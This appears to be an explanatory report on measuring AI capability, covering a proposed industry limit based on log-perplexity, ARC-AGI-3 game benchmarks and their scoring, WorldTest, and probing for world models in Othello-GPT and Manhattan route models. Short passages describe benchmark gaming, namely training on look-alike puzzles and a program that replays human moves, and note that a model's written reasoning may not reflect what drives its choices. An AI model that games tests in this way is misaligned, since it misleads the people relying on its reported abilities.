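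OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal, but it is still an outline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. He also gave no test for whether a new monitoring method is good enough, so two laboratories could agree to everything in the essay and still disagree about whether one of them was free to continue.

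The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation rather than a prediction from theory. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. The window also contains 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, where a model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, but there is no mathematical reason to expect a new ability at that value.

### Compression and intelligence

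Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor. A program can store a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller. In the example, "floor" takes about 0.7 bits and "glass" about 5.6. The four words together take about 11 bits, compared with 160 bits for storing their 20 characters, including spaces, at the usual 8 bits each. Anyone with the same model can recover the text by using the model to predict each token and the code to pick out the right one.

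The idea that compression is linked to intelligence is older than language models. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program able to reproduce the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Legg and Hutter later used the same preference for short programs in their measure of universal intelligence. Somebody who knows how objects fall can replace a thousand measurements of a falling glass's height with a formula and a starting height. On this view, understanding the fall means finding that short description. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team also thought of pretraining as compression, and preferred loss and perplexity to task-based benchmarks as its main metrics.

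Some tokens require something like understanding. If a text contains a short program followed by the number it prints, a model can predict the number confidently only if it works out what the program does or has seen the answer before. But log-perplexity averages these tokens with many easy ones. Suppose one token in a thousand requires hard reasoning, and a better model raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.90. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.0045. If the model instead learns a little more about how programmers lay out code, and raises the probability of one token in ten from 0.80 to 0.85, log-perplexity falls by about 0.006. Learning the layout improves the score more, although the reasoning matters far more to users.

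In published studies, average prediction error nevertheless tracks ability fairly well, at least among similar models. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity strongly predicted how well models learned from examples in the prompt, regardless of their size. Benchmark scores also rise roughly in a straight line as compression improves over a small range. Over a larger range, the line tends to bend into an S, because scores start near chance and cannot exceed 100 per cent. Extending the straight line to values no model has reached is therefore risky.

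Another problem with multiple-choice scores is that they depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model might double the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.20 while the probability of a tempting wrong answer rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The model has become better at predicting the correct answer, but it still picks the wrong one, so its score doesn't change. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on why AI progress is hard to plot, compares prediction error to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it, and makes a similar point about the Epoch Capabilities Index.

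Low prediction error also does not prove that a model's answers are correct, a caution PYMNTS attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity. If a new model is more confident than the old one, it scores better only if its accuracy has risen enough to match the added confidence.

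Suppose two models predict whether a glass will break. The first is right nine times in ten but always assigns its answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. The second is right eight times in ten and always assigns its answer 80 per cent. The first has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and the second about 0.50. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a forecaster who is nearly certain but wrong one time in ten is dangerous to rely on. But anyone who reads the score as a measure of accuracy would choose the less accurate model.

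### Comparing one laboratory with another

A tokeniser is the part of a language model that divides text into tokens, and different developers use different ones. Since log-perplexity is an average per token, it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text. (A byte is 8 bits, enough to store one ordinary English letter.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
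| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity, nats per token | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Total error, nats | 250 | 240 |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.346 |

Dividing the total by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits, and dividing by the text's 1,000 bytes then gives bits per byte. Model B predicts the text better than Model A, with fewer bits per byte. Its loss per token is higher because it splits the text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to guess. A limit in nats per token would therefore be stricter for B, and a developer could meet it by splitting the text into shorter tokens.

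Microsoft was the first large developer after OpenAI to publish a figure. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's own evaluation set, and it uses the same tokeniser. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, puts in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS writes that Suleyman considers the laboratories' scores not directly comparable. However, in his own statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), he calls these two companies' numbers "directly comparable".

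His doubts are about other laboratories. They use different tokenisers, so he suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte, and he calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) notes that Microsoft is also a shareholder in OpenAI and holds a licence to its models until 2032. The comparison therefore shows that close partners can share a test set. Google and Anthropic may be less willing to have a competitor's private code used to judge how advanced their models are.

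Converting to bits per byte also does not settle which text to test on. A laboratory that trains its models mostly on code will do better on a test made of code than one that trains mostly on prose or other languages, even if the models are equally intelligent. For example, Pachocki left out OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability. He presents perplexity as a measure that stays informative as benchmarks are replaced, but the test text also has to change from time to time.

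*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia et al., 2023) proposes measuring a model separately on 546 domains of text instead of assuming that a result on one carries over to the rest. A shared measure could do the same, but somebody would then have to decide how much each domain counts towards a limit. The same problem of choosing weights made universal intelligence and the ten-domain score hard to agree on.

There are doubts even about OpenAI's series taken alone. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and says OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small. If the error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and tokens are independent, a test of 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.015 nats, which is half the gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased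 model. With a million tokens, the standard error would be 0.0015 nats. Running both models on the same text measures the gap more precisely than this, because mostly the same passages are hard for both, but the gap could still differ on other code.

Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the series may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser divided the same code into 3 per cent fewer tokens, the figure for a model that predicted each byte as well as GPT-4 would rise from 0.91 to about 0.94, so a real improvement could appear as no change. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the series in bits per byte.

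### Progress outside pretraining

The curve is nearly flat for a long stretch. Mowshowitz sees little difference on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, its predecessor, got more than twice GPT-4's total on the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues. An error in the tokeniser correction might explain some of the flat stretch, but probably not all of it. OpenAI had also changed how it improved its models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than the model before it. Much of the improvement came from training after that stage, especially from teaching models to reason at length before answering.

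One of the weaknesses Pachocki lists for his proposal is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. He thinks pretraining creates abilities that later techniques only draw out. If he is right, log-perplexity indicates how much ability there is to draw out, which is arguably what a limit should restrict. But nobody can tell from the number how much that is or how long drawing it out will take. GPT-4 could already reason step by step in 2023, and developers spent the following years finding out what they could do with that ability. A limit set a little below GPT-4's 0.91 would probably have allowed GPT-5.2. Any agreement would therefore depend heavily on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, which would have to include tests of what the finished system can do in order to capture the effects of later training.

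Small improvements are also hard to interpret because the lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown. No model can reach zero, because some of the text, such as a name a programmer picked on a whim, is unpredictable. Suppose the lowest possible value on OpenAI's code is 0.50. GPT-6.2 then has 0.261 of avoidable error left, and the step to the unreleased model removes 11 per cent of it. If the lowest value is 0.65, the same step removes 26 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If he is right, a limit with equal steps of 0.03 would allow a bigger jump in ability each time.

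Mowshowitz quotes two staff members of METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, who welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit in many schemes for pacing development. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was less sure that it was exactly the right metric but considered it much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a new method lets a laboratory reach a log-perplexity of 0.76 with a tenth of the computing power, a limit on computing power would let it go much further, but a limit on log-perplexity would stop it at the same point as before. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power.

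The measure will become common only if the other laboratories adopt it. Anthropic had published no figures by the end of November. Mowshowitz urges Anthropic and Google to publish figures, but he concedes that securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market flotation ends. He would accept figures that cannot yet be compared between laboratories, because at first he cares most about how each developer's own models change over time. A company can track this with its own tokeniser and text, as long as it keeps both fixed. An industry-wide limit would require every laboratory to use the same text, or at least a conversion that they all trust.

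## How are systems tested on environments they have never seen?

A low log-perplexity shows that a model predicts text well, but not how it would handle something new, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of similar text. Testing that requires limiting what the system could have learned beforehand. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that any measure of intelligence must do this, and he has since helped build three benchmarks that try to.

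### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are the knowledge and assumptions a system starts with. Experience is what it has seen or practised, and generalisation difficulty is how much the tasks differ from that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this definition as the speed at which a system acquires a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

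Chollet does not accept skill alone as evidence of intelligence. With unlimited training data or hand-written rules, a developer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks, and it may still be unable to handle others. Suppose two people learn a new card game. Anna wins half her games against regular players after ten evenings, and Ben reaches the same level after a hundred. They are equally skilled, but Anna learned ten times as efficiently. If she grew up playing a nearly identical game, however, her ten evenings prove much less about how well she learns.

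Outsiders rarely know what data a language model was trained on, so they cannot measure its experience. They can instead choose tasks for which the training data should be of little help. Chollet also wants the tasks to rest on prior knowledge that people and machines can share. His benchmarks limit this to what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and can collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall, and some things pursue goals. This makes the measure explicitly human-centred. Legg and Hutter tried to cover every environment a computer can describe, whereas Chollet holds that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, and that people are the right comparison for general AI.

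*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. A system that already had every professional skill but could learn nothing new would do badly on Chollet's measure, but it could still do most people's work.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet published the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, together with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must produce the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier answers does not help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

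For years, machines solved few of the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent by having a computer try out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the benchmark's spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a surprising step change. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the benchmarks, attributes the improvement to models that reason at length before they answer.

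ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, such as applying one rule after another, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve every one. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

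The foundation questions some of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third benchmark, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. A developer can produce this kind of familiarity without the secret puzzles by having a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them and check the solutions, and then training on the reasoning that worked. Each secret puzzle is still new to the system, but like Anna, the system has had extensive practice at a nearly identical game.

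### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The model's instructions begin: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They explain how to submit an action, but not the rules, the controls or what counts as winning.

Each turn, the system receives a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It chooses one action from a small set that differs between games: up to five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The game then returns a new frame, or a short animation if something moves. Nothing changes until the system acts again, so quick reactions bring no advantage. When the system meets the hidden winning condition, the next level begins. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways.

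To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers use no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". They also compare the games with one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also test each level with a program that presses keys at random, and they accept the level only if the program wins no more than once in 10,000 tries.

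The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of which are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 private for its prize competition. Official scores come from the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones and different in kind. Outside researchers have only the public set. The paper *Schema* (2026), for example, reports results on those 25 games and their 183 levels. ARC Prize refuses to rank such results. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

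### How the score works

For each level that a system completes, the score compares its number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

The foundation's paper gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and a system 100. The ratio is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, so the system earns 1 per cent. (The formula printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent, but the text gives 115.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If the human baseline is 10 actions on every level, a game might go like this:

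| Level | Weight | System's actions | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 6.67% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5/15 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |
| Game | | | | 11.25% |

The game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40 per cent, so a very fast start does not make up for an unfinished game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

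These percentages reflect both how many levels a system finishes and how many actions it takes, so they are not the share of games solved. A system that finishes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels of each five-level game and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent. Even a score of 0.5 per cent need not mean complete failure, because a system would earn it by finishing only the first level of each five-level game with about 3.7 times the human number of actions. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run after five times the human median number of actions on a level, so the 100-action run in the paper's example would end before it could score.

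The human results need the same care. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and gave each game to ten of them. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level the first time they saw it. The claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for a level is the upper-median number of actions among those who completed it, for example the third-best of five. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare a system with everyone in the sample, including those who failed.

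The score counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for as long as its developer will pay for, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists this uncounted computation among the features of the scoring. The score therefore measures how much a system learns from each action, and a system that works out a thousand possible moves before making one is not penalized. This measure is reasonable for systems whose mistakes can do damage, such as robots. But it covers only part of Chollet's definition, because the scoring formula has no term for the training a system had before the game began.

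### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

At launch every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The exact figures depended on the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 0.37 per cent, at a time when the baseline was the second-best of ten players. The April version of the foundation's paper uses the gentler upper-median baseline and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50 per cent. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the next steps, and the later ones come from ARC Prize's own tests:

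| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump in score to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* offers a second explanation. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the secret ones. Some evidence for this comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in another that combined rules in a less common way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning cannot tell what data Anthropic used, but to state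 the rules before its first move, Opus 5 must have known them from earlier experience, which the score does not account for.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With a harness that preserves more of its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several reasoning settings. At the medium setting, the model scored 38.6 per cent and the run cost about $48,000. At the maximum, it scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000, or about $475 a game. The maximum setting cost less because the model took fewer actions when it reasoned longer, which meant fewer calls to the model. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to at most about $21 a game.

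ARC Prize also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This figure cannot cover all the levels in the run that scored 62.7 per cent, since a system that did so well on nearly every level would score far higher. The way the model played is more interesting for the study of world models, because it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

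OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That score extends the series in the table only if it came from the Standard harness. If it came from the other harness, the gain over GPT-6 Astra is a tenth of a percentage point.

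### Winning with the wrong rules

A system can finish a level without having understood it. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* describes a game in which Claude Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while using a false rule that a click teleports its character. The error did no harm until the second level, where the model had to match shapes precisely and failed. In another game, the model correctly inferred that movements were mirrored, but on the next level it inferred a rule about drilling that did not exist. Anyone who saw only the first-level scores would have credited it with a better world model than it had.

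A system can earn points by predicting whether an action will change the picture, without predicting what the change will be. A small neural network won a trial competition in 2025 by learning which actions would cause a change and then exploring those. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. Those games differed from the final set, so the score is not directly comparable with the launch scores.

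Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, try to test a system's model of its environment more directly. Their procedure, WorldTest, has two phases. In the first, the system explores an environment without a goal or reward. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop. The tester tells it beforehand what type of task will follow, but not the specific question. In the second phase, the tester turns the environment into a test, for example by hiding part of it or changing a rule, and scores what the system does.

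In the paper's notation, a function τ takes the original environment M and a randomly chosen question ξ, and produces a new environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Changing τ changes the type of task. The questions concern the environment as a whole, such as whether one state can ever lead to another, and a system may not be able to answer them by recalling what it saw while exploring. Because only behaviour counts, the same test works for people, language models and programs, whatever form their knowledge takes.

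AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. Some resemble old arcade games, while others simulate growing plants or sandcastles, and one kind is based on Nim, a strategy game in which players take turns removing objects. In 17 of them chance plays a part, so the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all. Warrier and colleagues explain them through someone who knows their own kitchen:

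| Task | What the system has to do | In the kitchen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a sequence with parts hidden, then choose the missing part of the last frame from six options | Judge how far the food in a covered pot has cooked | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Change detection | Act in a world where one rule changes partway through, and name the first step at which it did | Notice that somebody has moved the knives | 1 for the right step, less for a later one, 0 for one before the change |
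| Planning | Bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to start again | Carry out a set of recipes | 1 if it succeeds, 0 if not |

### People and models on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People scored nearly perfectly and did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. When the researchers ranked the models by computing cost per problem, scores rose steadily with cost in 25 environments but not in the other 18.

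The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers defined human performance. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results. On a pass-or-fail task, the human score is therefore perfect even if only five of the twenty passed. With six options, about three in twenty would be right by guessing. Each model had only one attempt at each problem. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because low scores from online participants often reflect a lack of effort. This is a fair concern, but the score represents an attentive and fairly successful person rather than an average one.

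They attribute part of the gap to how people explore. People reset every environment to its starting state at least once, while Claude never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means the same actions in the same order, the overlap was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Repeating actions this way looks like a simple controlled experiment, in which somebody changes one move in a series and watches for a difference. People also waited more, which can reveal what happens without intervention. That comparison is weaker, because the interface recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing, even if they were only thinking.

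The other part of the explanation is that, in the prediction tasks, the models sometimes noticed that the test contradicted the rules they had worked out but still answered according to those rules. More exploration would not fix this. Warrier and colleagues present all this as an association and say that only an experiment that changed how models explore could establish the cause. For example, researchers could tell a model to reset and repeat its moves, and see whether its scores rise. Warrier and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions affected the models' scores, although a large gap remained with every wording they tried.

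The paper has no results for the models of 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the Standard harness rose more than a hundredfold between March and September of that year, and GPT-6 Astra wrote down explicit rules as it played. Later systems have overtaken those the paper tested, so the gap it found on AutumnBench may no longer exist.

### What the two benchmarks can show

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that a system can explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Real work often requires all four together, and a developer cannot raise the score much by improving only one. A low score does not show why the system failed. It might have understood every rule but failed to guess what counts as winning, or it might have misread the grid. The foundation rules out misreading as the main obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a hand-made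 harness and zero without it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception affects the results more than planning does. This disagreement bears on whether the comparison with people is fair, because people see a coloured picture while a model may get 4,096 numbers.

ARC Prize can narrow the possibilities by reading the models' written reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote out the correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with what the models wrote at every step. This works only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what drives the models' choices.

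WorldTest separates some of the abilities from the start, because the system does not have to guess the goal and the three scores can differ. If Claude Opus had explored its shape-matching game under this procedure, a tester could have hidden the part of the grid where the character lands after a click and asked what was there. The model's mistaken belief in teleporting would have produced a wrong answer right away, instead of persisting until the second level. The evidence is still indirect, because detecting a change also takes a good memory for what happened earlier, and planning takes more than knowing the rules. Unlike probes, neither benchmark examines a model's internal workings.

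Testing a system both on ARC-AGI-3 and on predicting hidden parts of the same games could help explain its scores. A system that played well but predicted badly would probably be relying on effective habits of play rather than an understanding of the game. One that predicted well but played badly would seem to understand its surroundings but be unable to use that knowledge.

Both benchmarks leave out most of what makes real environments difficult. Their worlds consist of coloured cells with only simple versions of falling, bouncing and growing, so a perfect score would not show that a system can predict how a real glass breaks. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing happens while the system thinks. Some objects behave as if they had goals, and Nim has an opponent, but no task requires a system to negotiate, cooperate or work out what somebody else believes. The games are also short. The median human attempt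 at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, with a cut-off at 30 minutes, so neither benchmark would show whether a system can still use what it learned a week earlier. Warrier and colleagues suggest extending WorldTest to robotics, richer physics and settings with several agents. The procedure would still work there, but the tester must be able to reset the world and change its rules at will, which is much harder in a kitchen than in a grid.

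## How can one tell whether a system has an internal world model?

WorldTest measures what a system has learned about an environment by how it behaves there. Researchers also want to know whether language models have world models that nobody built into them. Some of their methods examine a model's internal activity, while others need only its answers, which are often all an outsider can get. Most experiments use small worlds, such as a board game or a street map, because a tester has to know the true rules to check whether a model has learned them.

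### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a player who loses track of the changes cannot tell which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They did not give it the board or the rules, but it learned to continue a game with moves that are nearly always legal.

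*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the analogy of a creature that overhears a game of Othello and starts calling out legal moves. Someone then finds two kinds of seeds nearby, laid out in a grid that matches the board. The natural explanation is that the creature uses the seeds to track the game. Similarly, a probe looks for a representation of the board inside a model.

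Othello-GPT turns the moves so far into a list of 512 numbers, h, which each of its eight layers revises. For every square, a linear probe calculates a score, w · h + b, for each of "empty", "mine" and "theirs", each with its own w and b, and picks the highest. Researchers fit w and b on games in which they know the board, then test the probe on others. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), such a probe classified 99.4 per cent of squares correctly over 1,000 new games. If its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right in about 68 per cent of positions.

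Li and colleagues tested whether probes could tell black discs from white ones. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), their linear probes read only 76 to 79 per cent of squares correctly, while their nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, read 88 to 98 per cent correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence is weak because a nonlinear probe might work out the board itself instead of finding it in the model. Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the model records discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white, and that a linear probe is enough to read this.

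High accuracy can still be weak evidence of a world model, because much of the board can be guessed by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring later flips. The figures in *How High Is 0.6?* imply that this method gets about 80 per cent of squares right. A linear probe for black and white scored 74.5 per cent, so its result is no evidence that the model tracks the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the way from the score for ignoring flips to a perfect score.

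Even if a probe could read the board perfectly from a model's activity, that would not prove that the model uses this information, which could be a by-product of something else. Editing the information and changing the model's predictions as a result is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model relies on the information when it chooses a move. Li and colleagues altered the activity of a model trained on Othello games so that the probe read one disc as flipped, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. Nanda and colleagues got the same kind of control with simple vector arithmetic.

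A failed probe proves much less than a successful one. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white pieces might have concluded that Othello-GPT has no accurate internal board, when they had looked for the wrong encoding. Testers also need to know in advance which features to look for, and nobody has a list of these for a kitchen as they do for the squares of an Othello board.

The Othello result holds for other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their activity to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites some evidence from a commercial model, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model represented a goal ahead of time and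 used it to shape the text leading up to that goal. This is a limited form of trying out an action before taking it, which Craik described in 1943.

### Comparing routes on a map

A tester without access to a model's internal activity can still check whether the model's outputs fit a single consistent world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures for this, which apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed, deterministic rules.

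Imagine a town with three junctions, A, B and C, and only one-way streets. One street leads east from A to B, another leads east from B to C, and a bypass leads west from C back to A. Every trip starts at A.

| Route so far | Ends at | Next turn | Next two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | B | East | East, west |
| East, east, west, east | B | East | East, west |
| East, east, west | A | East | East, east |

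Two of these routes end at B, so a model that has learned the map must allow exactly the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. The continuations it allows after a route to A must also differ in at least one case from those it allows after a route to B, which they call distinction. In this town the next turn is east from either junction, so a test that checks only the next turn would miss the difference. The difference appears one step later, because "east, east" is legal from A but not from B.

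Legal next moves can therefore be very weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game like Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into any column that still has room until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of the real differences between two routes that also appear in the model's outputs, and precision is the share of the differences in its outputs that are real. The compression score is the share of cases in which the model treats two routes to the same place alike, since any difference there is an error. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each turn a probability above 1 per cent.

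Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for trips across Manhattan. They built the directions from taxi records and a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each model learned from one of three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, or random wanderings.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Junction read by probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
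|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with changes | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The models did very well on ordinary trips. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, but it treated two routes to the same place alike only a tenth of the time. The model trained on random routes told different places apart almost perfectly, but it failed half the time to treat two routes to the same place alike. When the researchers drew the map implied by its directions, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others. A map they drew from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

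The detour experiment helps show whether the low scores of a model trained on shortest routes come from a faulty map of the streets. They might partly reflect efficient driving, since such a model has little reason to suggest a legal turn that leads away from the destination. At each step, with a certain probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, and let it continue from there. Without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, 66 per cent were valid, and with a 10 per cent chance, only 6 per cent were. A driver with a correct map would have found another way. The model trained on random routes did far better, and still completed about half its trips when the researchers replaced three turns in four.

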